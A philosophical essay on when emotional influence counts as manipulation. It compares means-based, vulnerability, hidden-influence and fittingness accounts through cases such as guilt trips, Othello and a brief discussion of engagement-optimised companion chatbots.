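# When Emotional Influence Becomes Manipulation: Wrongful Means and the Exploitation of Vulnerability

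## Emotional influence and the question of manipulation

In ordinary speech, "manipulation" refers to loosely related ways of influencing people that fall somewhere between reasoning with them and forcing them, and the word usually implies criticism. Much manipulation works through emotion. Shlomo Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, dates the first philosophical papers on what manipulation means to the 1970s, with few following until the 2000s. Philosophers still disagree about which acts count as manipulation and what is wrong with them.

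Robert Noggle opens *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with a hypothetical example. Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. His reasons have not persuaded her, and he is unwilling to force her. He might charm her until she wants to please him, make her feel guilty for preferring her own plan, or play on a fear she already has about the plan until she gives way. He might also let her know that he will sulk or stop being her friend if she goes ahead.

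Noggle thinks we could reasonably call any of these manipulation, but if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, perhaps Irving does not manipulate her by making her feel guilty about it. He may use the same words and tone whether or not the plan is immoral, but only an immoral plan gives Tonya something to feel guilty about.

### Persuasion, deception and coercion

Cohen locates manipulation by its distance from three neighbours: rational persuasion, deception and coercion. Each needs a definition before the comparison is any use.

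Rational persuasion means offering someone what you take to be good reasons and relying on those reasons to convince them. *Manipulation* (Harrison, 2015), a review of an essay collection with the same title, describes the philosopher Moti Gorin's account of the ideal case. The persuader believes that the reasons support the act, the method (a sound argument, for instance) reliably leads towards those reasons, and the other person changes her mind because of them. Irving tried rational persuasion before the story began.

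*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. An attempt that fools nobody does not count. A person can deceive without lying or even making a statement. An unmarried man can do so by wearing a wedding ring, and a speaker can do so with a true sentence chosen to lead the listener to a false conclusion. Fraud is deception for gain, as when a car dealer winds back the odometer to get a better price.

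Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what a person does. Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion* distinguishes physical coercion, such as pushing or imprisoning someone, from coercion that works on the will. The standard example of the second kind is a robber saying "Your money or your life". To threaten someone is to propose making them worse off if they refuse, whereas to make them an offer is to propose making them better off if they agree.

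Whether a proposal makes someone "worse off" depends on what it is compared with. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still shapes the debate, imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does as he asks. The proposal is an offer when compared with what normally happens, but a threat when compared with what morality requires, since nobody should be beating the man at all.

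Irving's warning about the friendship is worded as a threat, and it leaves Tonya worse off than she could have expected to be. It is less clear that it leaves her worse off than morality requires, because he may not owe her his friendship. Allen Wood, another contributor to the collection that Harrison reviews, offers a different test, on which a person who is coerced into a choice makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. The robber's victim has no such alternative, but Tonya can usually lose a friend and carry on with her plan. By Wood's test, Irving has made her alternative less attractive without taking it away, which is roughly what Wood counts as manipulation.

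Cohen offers counterexamples to most of the simple accounts that treat manipulation as a mild form of one of these neighbouring concepts, or a blend of them. Suppose a woman goes out of her way to please anyone who flatters her. A colleague who needs her help praises her at every opportunity, but only for things he admires. Cohen argues that he has manipulated her without communicating a single falsehood. In another case, a stranger asks a man in a foul mood for directions. The man knows the way but says he has no idea, so that the stranger will leave him alone. He has lied, but Cohen denies that he has manipulated anyone, because he has no scheme for the stranger to play a part in and pays no attention to how the stranger's mind works. I find the flattery case more convincing.

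 A theorist who models manipulation on deception can answer the other one by saying that a plain lie is just manipulation at its crudest.

Manipulation cannot be defined as all influence other than persuasion and coercion, because some of that influence does not seem manipulative. For example, you might smile at a clerk in the hope of getting better service. The smile is neither an argument nor a threat, and hardly anyone would call it manipulative.

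### Which influences, and how wrong

It helps to separate two questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation calls the identification question and the evaluation question. The first is which influences are manipulative. The second is whether manipulation is wrong and, when it is, what makes it wrong.

How you define manipulation limits what you can say about whether it is wrong, and vice versa. If you count every influence besides persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and also hold that manipulation is always wrong, you have to condemn smiling at a clerk. To avoid that conclusion, you could either narrow the definition or accept that manipulation is sometimes permissible.

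Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, the way murder is defined as wrongful killing. Wood's objection to this definition is that a moral argument should point to facts about the situation that give us reason to condemn it, and calling something manipulation cannot supply those facts if the word already means that it is wrong.

To test how wrong manipulation is, Noggle changes the story so that Tonya is a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator who could manipulate her into revealing where it is. If manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, Irving must not do it, even if the bomb goes off. Few philosophers accept that, for much the same reason that few follow Kant in holding that one may never lie.

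A more moderate view is that manipulation is always wrong to some degree ("pro tanto" wrong), but other reasons can outweigh that wrong. On this view, Irving may manipulate Tonya because the lives of the people in the city are at stake, but he should make an honest appeal instead if it would get him the location just as surely.

Others hold only that there is a presumption against manipulation, which some situations cancel altogether. If the bomb cancels it, Irving has no moral reason to look for a gentler method. Marcia Baron defends a combination of the two views. In her view, a playwright who works on an audience's feelings and a footballer who feints do nothing wrong, because the setting cancels the presumption. Where nothing cancels it, manipulation is wrong to some degree and needs a weighty reason to justify it.

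Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. He can say this partly because he applies the word broadly, including to many small non-rational influences that put an insecure person at ease or smooth over an awkward moment. Some of his disagreement with Baron is therefore about what counts as manipulation, and would remain even if they agreed on how to judge the conduct in every case.

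### When an emotion fits

The qualification about Tonya's guilt assumed that guilt can be right or mistaken. On the dominant view in philosophy, an emotion presents its object as a certain way. Fear presents a thing as dangerous, and anger presents an act as a slight. An emotion is fitting when its object really is that way and the strength of the feeling is proportionate.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on emotion, fear of a shark swimming beside you is fitting because the shark is dangerous, while fear of flying is unfitting because plane accidents are so rare.

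Fit is a narrow notion that people easily confuse with other kinds of approval. Amusement at a sexist joke may fit, if the joke is funny, and still be morally objectionable. A customer without a receipt may get a refund by shouting at a shop assistant, but his anger does not fit if the assistant has done nothing to deserve it. Fit also differs from having good evidence. A swimmer who mistakes a remote-controlled replica for a real shark has good reason to be afraid, but her fear does not fit because nothing near her is dangerous.

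Emotions can also conflict with beliefs. Many people know that flying is safe but still fear it. One person can therefore cause an unfitting fear in another without giving her any false belief. If Irving had done that to Tonya, it would not have counted as deception under the traditional definition, which concerns only beliefs.

### The central dispute

Many accounts of manipulation, called means accounts, locate the fault in the method by which one person changes what another believes, feels or does. For some, the fault is influence that the target does not notice and could not easily notice; for some, it is trickery that leaves her with a false belief or an unfitting emotion; and for some, it is pressure that penalizes refusal without amounting to coercion.

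On the vulnerability account, influence can be manipulative and wrong, even without deceit or pressure, because it exploits a person's vulnerability. A vulnerability is a lasting or temporary condition that makes someone easier to harm or easier to sway against her own interests or judgment. Exploiting it means gaining from it unfairly or disrespectfully, and accounts differ on which of the two is required.

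Both ideas were present as early as 1978, when Joel Rudinow began from a definition of manipulation that listed deception, pressure and "playing on a supposed weakness". He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at such a weakness, and dropped it as a separate item.

The accounts lead to different conclusions about a variation on the story. Suppose Tonya's mother has just died and Irving is almost the only person she talks to. He is fond of her, doesn't lie to her or threaten her, and says openly what he wants. But he asks her in the evening, when she is loneliest, because he knows she will find it hardest to disappoint him then.

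Someone who holds a means account must find something hidden, deceitful or pressuring in what Irving did, most obviously in its timing, or else clear him. Someone who holds the vulnerability account can fault him directly for taking advantage of her grief, but must then explain which gains from other people's troubles are unfair. Undertakers and doctors also earn their living from people in distress, and most of them do nothing wrong.

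"Means" also has a different use in moral philosophy. Kant's Formula of Humanity forbids treating a person merely as a means, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in *Treating Persons as Means*. A means of influence is something Irving uses on Tonya, such as charm or a threat, but when he treats her merely as a means, he uses Tonya herself. Massimo Renzo connects the two ideas by arguing that a manipulator turns the target's own capacity to reason and choose to the manipulator's ends, and so uses her in the way Kant prohibited. But someone can treat a person merely as a means without manipulating them, as a robber does when he threatens a victim with a gun.

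The dispute matters in practice for any product whose maker earns more when people use it for longer. Cohen counts much website design as an attempt to manipulate visitors into staying on the page. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries different content, notifications and layouts and keeps those that hold people's attention. Engagement optimisation means selecting a system's behaviour in this way so that people use it for longer, more often or more intensely.

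Companion chatbots are conversational AIs that people use as friends, partners or confidants. A developer who accepts a means account of manipulation would search a chatbot's conversations for false statements, concealed steering and penalties for saying goodbye, and would conclude that it isn't manipulative if there were none. On the vulnerability account, the developer would also have to find out who stays longest and why. If lonely people stay because they are lonely, and the company makes its money from them, the chatbot could be exploiting them even if it is honest and gentle.

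## Hidden influence and influence that bypasses reasoning

Manipulation seems like the opposite of rational persuasion, so philosophers often say that it "bypasses" the target's reasoning. They have used the word in at least three senses. It can mean that the target's reasoning plays no part in what she does, that she reasons without noticing what is influencing her, or that she notices the influence but still lets something that isn't a reason affect her decision.

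### No deliberation at all

In the popular picture of subliminal advertising, the words "Drink Coke" flash up too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience buys Coke without thinking about it. People tend to imagine hypnosis and conditioning in much the same way. Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks this picture almost certainly exaggerates how well these techniques work, but he holds that anyone who could use them this way would be manipulating people.

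The philosopher Eric Cave distinguishes a person's conscious "concerns" from her unconscious motives, and he calls influence that works through the unconscious ones "motive manipulation." Suppose a salesman persuades a customer because he resembles her father, whose approval she doesn't know she still wants. If he is exploiting that desire, he has bypassed her deliberation in Cave's sense. Cave does not claim that all manipulation works this way.

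Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reasoning would be far too narrow. Noggle lists ten things Irving might do to change Tonya's mind, including nagging her and making her doubt her own judgment, and none of them stops her deliberating. Emotional influence often makes people deliberate more, as when guilt keeps them awake.

### Influence outside awareness

A more promising idea is that the target deliberates but does not notice the influence. Ware (1981), in *The Concept of Manipulation*, put forward an early version, complaining that theorists had hardly studied manipulation although people alleged it all the time. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, lists the four conditions that Ware set for saying that A manipulated B:

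- A's intervention changes B's tastes, lifestyle or values, or the goods B chooses, or B's reasons for choosing them, or the weight those reasons carry.
- A restricts or "structures" B's alternatives, for instance by withholding information, so that B is more likely to choose as A wishes.
- B does not know, or does not understand, how A is affecting his choices.
- We would normally hold a moral agent in A's position responsible for all the results.

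B's ignorance distinguishes manipulation here, because people who face an argument or a threat generally know what the other party is trying to do.

The best-known version of the hidden-influence account comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making "by targeting and exploiting" her "decision-making vulnerabilities". Influence is covert if she isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her decision. A manipulator can plant a false belief, or can tempt her or make her feel guilty, provided she doesn't notice the strategy at the time. They think the main harm is to her autonomy.

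They mention a case that fits the definition well. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents which allegedly described how the company could tell from posts and pictures when teenagers were feeling "stressed", "useless" or like "a failure". Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements at them, but did not deny that it could. If an advertiser did target teenagers this way, a girl might see an advertisement for diet pills on the night she feels useless. She wouldn't know why it appeared that night, and couldn't easily find out.

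Secrecy alone doesn't make influence wrong, though. A nurse might lower her voice to calm a frightened patient without the patient noticing. Susser and colleagues can say she isn't manipulating the patient, because their definition also requires exploiting a vulnerability, and they distinguish exploiting a weakness in someone's decision-making from trying to correct it. This seems right, but it means that a leading means account already relies partly on exploitation. It still disagrees with the vulnerability account about people who exploit a vulnerability openly, which Susser and colleagues don't count as manipulation.

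Guilt trips are the obvious difficulty for the view that manipulation must be hidden. Suppose a mother sighs on the phone that she supposes she'll be alone again at Christmas. Her son knows what she is doing, but he feels terrible and books the train anyway. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) cites the philosopher Anne Barnhill, who observes that we can be "lucidly aware that we're being manipulated into feeling guilt" and still act on the guilt. Nagging is an even clearer case, because people always notice when they are being nagged.

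Susser and colleagues reply that the mother was probably trying to influence her son covertly and failed to hide it. We may call her manipulative, meaning that she often attempts manipulation, but strictly speaking she succeeds only when he doesn't see what she is doing. They reason that a person who knows about an influence can allow for it when deciding. This is plausible for many biases. A patient who is told that an operation has a 90% survival rate can notice the framing and remind himself that one patient in ten dies. Guilt is harder to allow for, since the son may understand his mother's methods completely and feel no better. The reply also doesn't fit a child nagging for an ice cream, who isn't trying to hide anything.

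Jongepier and Klenk suggest other ways to rescue the account. One is to reclassify open guilt trips and pressure tactics as coercion. But the son isn't coerced by Wood's test, because he has an acceptable alternative, which is to stay at home and feel bad. Another is to distinguish two kinds of awareness. Someone might know in a detached way that an app or a charming date is influencing her, but lose that awareness while she is absorbed in the app or the date. This describes some experiences of being charmed, but not the son's case, because he is thinking about his mother's tactics as they succeed.

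Jongepier and Klenk also point out that people complain about advertising even when they recognize how it is trying to influence them, such as targeted advertisements for camping gear that appear just after they watch an outdoor documentary. If manipulation had to be hidden, anyone who called such advertising manipulative would be misusing the word. It's more likely that being hidden makes manipulation harder to resist, as Noggle suggests, but isn't what makes it manipulation.

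### Hidden intentions

Perhaps a person can be manipulated even if she notices the influence, so long as she misreads the intention behind it. Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deceiving people about one's intentions. He writes that the manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, similarly defines political manipulation as an intentional attempt by A to cause B to will, prefer, intend or act other than as A takes B's will, preference or intention to be, by methods that "obscure and render deniable A's intentions" towards B. One of his examples is a lobbying organisation that prints marketing material to look like a utility bill.

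This handles many emotional cases that were difficult for the hidden-influence account. Suppose a man courts a widow for her savings. She notices the flowers and phone calls, knows they are making her fond of him, and knows he wants money when he asks for a loan. But she is mistaken about why he is courting her. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, likewise has to pass for a friend while he feeds Othello's jealousy.

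But the nagging child obviously wants an ice cream, and teenagers who press a friend to smoke obviously want him to smoke. Noggle adds a political example, the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election, in which a small girl counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion and a voice hints that Barry Goldwater would start a war. People often cite it as a textbook case of manipulation, yet it was obvious to viewers that its makers wanted votes against Goldwater.

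Guilt trips can involve a second, hidden intention, but they don't seem to need one to be manipulative. A defender might point to a mother who presents her sigh as plain sadness when she produced it for effect, and no doubt some mothers do this. But if her son accused her of trying to make him feel guilty, and she said "Of course I am", it would be odd to conclude that the manipulation had stopped. *Modulated feelings* (Fischer and Illies, 2018) retells a similar case from Rudinow. Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife, who wants him at home, poses seductively in front of him. When he accuses her of manipulating him, she admits it. Rudinow thinks it is obvious that she is attempting to manipulate Jones and that she isn't trying to deceive him.

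Whitfield sometimes retreats to the weaker claim that a manipulator needs only "plausible deniability". Noggle asks to whom the denial must be plausible, and how plausible it must be. His more basic objection is that people have reason to hide their intention to do almost anything others would object to. A car thief has reason to hide his intention to steal, but nobody thinks the concealment is what makes it theft. Manipulators may likewise hide their intentions because what they are doing is already objectionable.

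### Non-rational influence

On the remaining version of the bypassing view, influence can be manipulative even when the target is aware of it. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". One way to develop this idea is to say that a manipulator introduces non-rational influences into someone's deliberation. The mother's sigh then counts as manipulative whether or not her son sees through it, because he already knew that she would be alone and the sigh gives him no new reason to come home.

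Much innocent influence is also non-rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three examples. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets can frighten smokers without telling them anything new. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks you to imagine how it would feel to have done to you what you are about to do, and that feeling may influence you more than any fact. A man who wears a good suit on a first date hopes to make an impression, although his clothes that evening are poor evidence of what he is usually like. It would be strange to call any of this manipulation, at least in the word's usual critical sense.

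If you drop the criticism and say that all three manipulate harmlessly, you still have to explain what separates harmless from harmful manipulation. Raz's verb "pervert" doesn't settle the matter either. To pervert a decision is already to make it worse, and someone who frightens a smoker with an accurate picture of a diseased lung has arguably made the smoker's decision better.

Manipulation may not require non-rational influence. Jongepier and Klenk describe an example of Gorin's in which a politician who doesn't care at all about the environment learns that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office. The voters have reasoned well from true premises, yet she seems to have manipulated them.

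### Counting emotion as part of reason

Frightening pictures and the Golden Rule pose a problem only if emotion and reason are opposed, and many philosophers deny that they are. Anger at an injustice is a rational response to it, and a person who felt nothing would be missing something about it. If emotional appeals can be a form of rational persuasion, the health warning and the Golden Rule need not count as manipulation. Neither do Churchill's wartime speeches, which Noggle gives as an example of stirring people's emotions without manipulating them.

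If fear can be a way of responding to reasons, we can no longer use the bypassing view to identify which emotional appeals are manipulative. The cigarette packet works through fear, but so does a salesman who tries to sell a new mother an alarm by showing her photographs of burgled nurseries, in a town where burglary is almost unknown. To condemn only the salesman, we need a standard for telling good appeals to fear from bad ones, which is more or less what the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to provide. The obvious standard is whether the fear fits the situation. The mother's fear doesn't, but then our objection is that the salesman tricked her, whether or not he bypassed her reasoning.

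Several philosophers still hold that manipulation works against reason, but no longer claim that it bypasses reason. Jason Hanna suggests that at least some manipulation uses non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Renzo thinks the manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. These accounts clearly improve on the bypassing view because they allow that a manipulated person may be thinking hard and that fear can help someone think.

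The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are many kinds of reason, and that these philosophers have yet to say which kind manipulation interferes with. The objection matters especially for guilt. Suppose a charity's fundraiser makes a man feel so guilty that he gives away his holiday money. He may have responded better to his moral reasons and worse to his prudential ones. Whether the fundraiser manipulated him seems to depend on which kind of reason we mean.

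### Changing how an end feels

Fischer and Illies agree that manipulation bypasses reason to some extent, but they think this leaves out how it works. They start from a theory of action that goes back to Aristotle, in which a person acts because she has an end ("I want something sweet") and sees that she can achieve it ("there is chocolate in the cupboard"). Thomas Aquinas distinguished ends we want for their own sake, such as truth, from ends we want because they are useful or because they are pleasant. Fischer and Illies match each of these three kinds with a way of influencing people. You can give someone reasons to think an end is worth having for its own sake. You can make something more useful to her, for example by lowering its price. Or you can make it more pleasant, as a parent does by putting sugar in the porridge. They call this third way manipulation.

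On their "Pleasurable-Ends-Model", one person manipulates another if three conditions hold. First, she gets him to do, desire or believe what she wants him to. Second, she does so without force or the threat of it, so that he could have acted otherwise. Third, she "actively changes the emotional attraction of some end", so that he becomes more or less inclined to act on it.

This explains the cases of open manipulation that the hidden-influence account could not. Jones's wife makes staying at home more attractive and the mother makes staying away less attractive, but neither needs to hide anything. In *Sense and Sensibility*, Fanny Dashwood talks her husband out of providing for his half-sisters. She offers what look like arguments, but Fischer and Illies think the real influence is emotional. She is unpleasant to disagree with, and she makes each of his generous thoughts a little uncomfortable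 until he is relieved to give them up.

The model is much less useful for distinguishing benign influence from wrongful influence, which is not its purpose. It is meant to provide a neutral description that ethicists can then use. Under this model, whoever sugars the porridge manipulates people, and so does a canteen manager who makes food look delicious, whether he does it with chips to increase his profits or with salad to improve his customers' diet.

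Their most striking example shows a problem with this neutrality. In 1990, shortly before the First Gulf War, a sobbing young woman called Nayirah told an informal congressional hearing that Iraqi soldiers in Kuwait had taken incubators from a hospital and left the babies to die. The story was false, and it later came out that she was the Kuwaiti ambassador's daughter, that she had never worked at the hospital, and that the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton was behind the performance. Fischer and Illies set the lie aside and argue that the film of her testimony was manipulative because of how it worked on people's feelings. If the firm had instead filmed a real nurse weeping as she told a true story, the film would have changed the emotional attraction of going to war in the same way, so by their conditions it would still have manipulated the public. That may be right, but this version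 lacks most of what was wrong with the actual film, and their model doesn't account for the difference.

Fischer and Illies do give one argument about wrongness, which is that bypassing someone's reason is not harmful in itself because the person remains free to ignore the impulse. This is not very convincing, because you are also free to disbelieve a liar, and he still wrongs you by lying.

### The disclosure test

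The political theorists Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea focus on whether the influencer is honest with the target. Dowding had earlier proposed two conditions for honest emotional appeals, which Noggle summarises. The speaker must feel the emotion he expresses, and the same thing must arouse it in both him and the listener. A politician breaks the second condition if he fears immigration because immigrants may vote for his opponents, but spreads the fear by describing them as criminals.

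Dowding and Oprea later set two looser conditions for influence in general. The first, "suitable reasons", requires the influencer to believe that the reasons he offers support his claim, even if he has other reasons for not accepting it or acting on it. For example, a recovering alcoholic can recommend the local brewery over a multinational without drinking either's beer. The second, "testimonial honesty", requires him to intend to give relevant and truthful information and not to hide information that bears on his intentions. Influence that meets both conditions is not manipulative, and influence that fails either is manipulative to some degree. Whether influence is manipulative therefore depends on what the influencer intends, whereas on Klenk's account carelessness can be enough.

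Much influence offers the target no evident reasons. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level, for example, doesn't tell anyone why. Dowding and Oprea count such influence as manipulative, but often only mildly so. To judge the degree, they propose a hypothetical disclosure test, based on how embarrassed the influencer would be to state with full honesty what he is doing and why, and whether the target would feel manipulated on hearing it. The cafeteria manager could put up a sign saying that people tend to choose what is at eye level and that he would like them to eat more fruit. A supermarket manager would be less keen to announce that the products at eye level are there because their makers paid the most.

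The test works well on Irving's evening request to Tonya after her mother's death. He was open about what he wanted, but to be fully honest he would also have had to say something like, "I waited until the evening because that's when you are loneliest, and I thought you would find it hardest to say no." Most people would be ashamed to say that to a grieving friend, and Tonya would very likely feel manipulated if he did. So although his request sounded frank, he was hiding his reason for asking in the evening. A health official, by contrast, could explain her frightening cigarette packet without embarrassment. She chose the picture because smokers were ignoring the figures, and she thinks they ought to be frightened.

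Embarrassment is a rough guide, since some people feel very little shame. A harder case for Dowding and Oprea is the sincere guilt-tripper. Suppose a father believes that his daughter betrays the family by moving to another city, and tearfully tells her so. He offers reasons he accepts and hides nothing. He meets both conditions, which do not require his reasons to be good, and his words could serve unchanged as a disclosure statement. If he has manipulated her, the fault must lie in the guilt itself, which she does not deserve.

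Irving could also pass the test by telling Tonya exactly why he chose the evening and then asking her anyway. Dowding and Oprea generally hold that disclosing one's reasons can stop this sort of influence from being manipulative, provided the influencer can stand behind those reasons. Yet they make an exception of sorts for a Twitter user who knows that the algorithm picks posts to provoke her emotions. Knowing this doesn't make the posts feel any less manipulative, they say, because she disagrees with the reasons behind the algorithm and still can't override its effect on her. Tonya may be in the same position, since she now knows why Irving came in the evening but is still lonely and still finds it hard to refuse him.

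## Deceit that produces feelings the facts do not warrant

The tearful father who accuses his daughter of betraying the family hides nothing from her, yet she ends up with guilt she doesn't deserve. Some philosophers think this undeserved guilt is what makes such influence manipulative. They see manipulation as trickery that leaves its target in a mental state the facts don't support, a position they reached by widening the older view that manipulation is always deceptive.

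### Goodin's test

The political theorist Robert Goodin set out the narrow view in his 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics*. According to his test, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an interference is manipulative only if it is both deceptive and contrary to the "putative will" of the people it affects. Noggle explains a person's putative will as the choice she would have made if nobody had manipulated her. A lie that confirms a voter in the choice she was going to make anyway therefore does not count as manipulation.

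Goodin understood deception broadly. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a workshop draft of a chapter she published in 2014, Barnhill retells his example of the US government renaming its War Department the Department of Defense. Defense implies a threat, so people who adopt the new name assume there is one, although nobody has said so. Goodin also described overwhelming people with information until they are desperate for someone to make sense of it. In Barnhill's illustration, a member of Congress gives a speech full of acronyms about a spending bill and then holds up a chart with a single red line pointing down.

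Even this broad notion of deception excludes many emotional appeals. Noggle sees nothing deceptive in how the Daisy advertisement used fear of nuclear war. A defender of Goodin could say the advertisement falsely implied that Goldwater would start such a war, but its makers may have believed that he would. Noggle also mentions people's tendency to follow the crowd, which Jim Jones exploited in his People's Temple. Showing someone what everyone else is doing need not deceive her.

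### From false beliefs to faulty states

In 1995, Claudia Mills defined a manipulator as someone who tries to change another person's beliefs and desires by offering "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", while knowing that they are bad. This definition covers more than lying, because a true statement can be a bad reason.

It still covers only cases in which someone offers a reason. Barnhill's counterexample is a homeowner who bakes cookies before an open house because the smell will make buyers keener. The homeowner manipulates the buyers without arguing for anything, because a delicious smell is a poor reason to buy a house. A baker who puts fresh cookies in an open window uses the same smell on passers-by but doesn't manipulate them, since the smell is a good reason to buy a cookie.

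Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, proposed a definition of manipulation that covers influence through smells as well as reasons. He describes the target's beliefs, desires and emotions as "psychological levers" that a manipulator adjusts. Each lever has an ideal setting, and a person acts manipulatively when they try to make a lever fall short, or further short, of that setting.

Each lever has its own ideal. A belief should be true, and a person should attend to it only when it is relevant to what she is deciding. Someone can therefore manipulate her with only true statements, by drawing her attention to something irrelevant or distracting her from what matters. A desire should follow the person's own view of what she has most reason to do. This is why Noggle counts temptation as manipulation, even when the tempter says only true things. For example, Satan reminds the fasting Christ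 that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread.

An emotion should meet several ideals, including being based on true beliefs and being the right kind of emotion for the situation. In one of Noggle's examples, Peter, Paul and Mary have planned a picnic, and Mary has to cancel. Some disappointment is appropriate, but Paul dislikes Mary and wants Peter to dislike her too, so he tries to make Peter angry with her. Peter's anger doesn't suit what happened, even though he has no false beliefs about it.

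Noggle takes a further ideal from the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who argued that emotions direct attention, as when fear makes you notice a tornado. Ideally, an emotion draws attention to what matters most in the situation. A manipulator can interfere by using emotion to draw attention to something that matters less. For example, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. Gretel already knows he would prefer Chinese food, so she learns nothing from his sulking. He wants her sympathy to make her give his preference more weight than it should have tonight.

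The same methods can also move people towards the ideal. Noggle says that if you describe starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves, you have not manipulated him, although you have not exactly argued with him either. He calls this "non-rational counselling". His account can therefore distinguish the health official who uses frightening cigarette packets from the salesman who talks about burgled nurseries, which the idea of bypassing reason could not do.

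### Iago and Othello

*Othello* shows how faults of attention, belief and emotion can reinforce one another. Iago first draws Othello's attention to Cassio leaving Desdemona by muttering that he doesn't like it. Otherwise, Othello would probably have thought nothing of it. Iago then asks leading questions and breaks off as if he knew more than he cared to say, until Othello is going over his marriage for clues, even though Iago hasn't yet asserted that Desdemona is unfaithful.

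Once Othello is suspicious, ordinary things start to look like evidence. Desdemona pleads for Cassio to get his post back, and a handkerchief she has mislaid turns up in Cassio's possession. Othello comes to believe that she is unfaithful, which Iago knows to be false. Iago achieves this mostly by insinuation. Noggle overstates the point in writing that he does so "without lying outright", since Iago falsely claims to have seen Cassio wipe his beard with the handkerchief.

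Jealousy fits the facts only if the other person really is involved with someone else. Desdemona is not, so Othello's jealousy doesn't fit, though it may be an understandable response to the evidence he thinks he has. The jealousy then directs his attention. De Sousa says that emotions "ask the questions that judgement answers with beliefs", and Othello asks about the handkerchief when he ought to ask why Iago is telling him all this.

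Goodin could also call this manipulation, since Othello's belief is false. But by Noggle's definition, producing an unwarranted emotion can be manipulation even without deceit. If Desdemona had been unfaithful and Iago had told Othello the truth, jealousy would have been warranted, but a murderous rage would not. Iago would still have manipulated Othello, by this definition, if he had deliberately worked him up to that rage.

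Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, gives a more everyday case of jealousy without deception. Megan feels that Darcy has been neglecting her, so she flirts with a shop assistant in front of him, catches his eye and winks. Darcy knows that she is only trying to make him jealous, but feels jealous anyway. "Trickery" is a slightly misleading word here, since Megan hasn't fooled him about anything. But if she has no interest in the assistant, his jealousy is unfitting, like fear of flying, and on the trickery account that can be enough for manipulation.

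### Barnhill's condition about self-interest

Barnhill thinks Noggle's definition of manipulation is almost right but too broad. It would include slipping someone a drug to make her agreeable, telling a plain lie, and glaring at a stranger at a sale until she lets go of a coat. Barnhill excludes the drug by requiring the influence on the person's mind to be direct. She adds exceptions for lying and intimidation, and admits that this looks ad hoc.

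Her more interesting change concerns self-interest. She imagines President George W. Bush hesitating over whether to invade Iraq and approve torture. His adviser Karl Rove tells him that tough decisions will help him get re-elected, and Bush goes ahead for that reason. In Barnhill's example, Rove himself considers this too selfish a motive for starting a war. Rove has manipulated Bush by Noggle's definition, but Barnhill thinks he has only given him advice. In a second invented scene, Dick Cheney gets Bush to make the same decisions by flattering Bush's image of himself as a cowboy who makes hard choices. She thinks Cheney does manipulate him.

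The definition she published in 2014 keeps Noggle's ideals but adds a condition. A manipulator directly influences someone so that the person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of those ideals, in a way that is "typically not in her self-interest" or is unlikely to be in that situation. The draft also describes this as making someone succumb to a weakness. She needs the word "typically" because manipulation can benefit people. For example, a nurse gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by asking flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. He benefits, but doing things because someone flirts with you is not usually in your self-interest.

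The condition gives an odd result for Fanny Dashwood, who talks her husband out of providing for his half-sisters. Intuitively, she manipulates him, yet she does so by making him more selfish, and he ends up richer. If Barnhill replied that meanness is bad for a man in the long run, then Bush's selfishness would presumably be bad for him too, and Rove would be a manipulator after all. Noggle's broader definition handles Fanny's case better, provided one accepts that Rove is also a manipulator.

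### Two guilty daughters

Barnhill's most useful examples concern guilt. In both, a father called Mike spends a weekend making his daughter Janice feel very guilty. In the first, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil. Mike thinks she should save her money, but he keeps telling her that the country is dangerous and that her parents will be sick with fear. She cancels the trip. In the second, Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Mike keeps telling her that it was wrong and that she should return the money, and she does. Barnhill thinks he manipulates her only in the first case.

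Mike's technique does not easily explain this. In both cases he is equally persistent and relies on guilt, and Janice may see perfectly well what he is doing. The difference is that only the embezzler has something to feel guilty about. An adult does not wrong her parents by going on holiday, even if they worry. Janice might fittingly regret worrying them, but guilt would not be fitting, because she has not wronged them.

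The holiday case is complicated because Mike conceals his real objection. Mills could condemn him for offering a reason that isn't his own, if Mike also thought it a bad one, and Dowding and Oprea could condemn him for hiding his motive. To test fittingness by itself, suppose that Mike doesn't care about the money and really is terrified of Brazil, so everything he says about his fear is honest. If he keeps pressing Janice until she feels that going would be cruel, while knowing that it wouldn't be, he still seems to be manipulating her.

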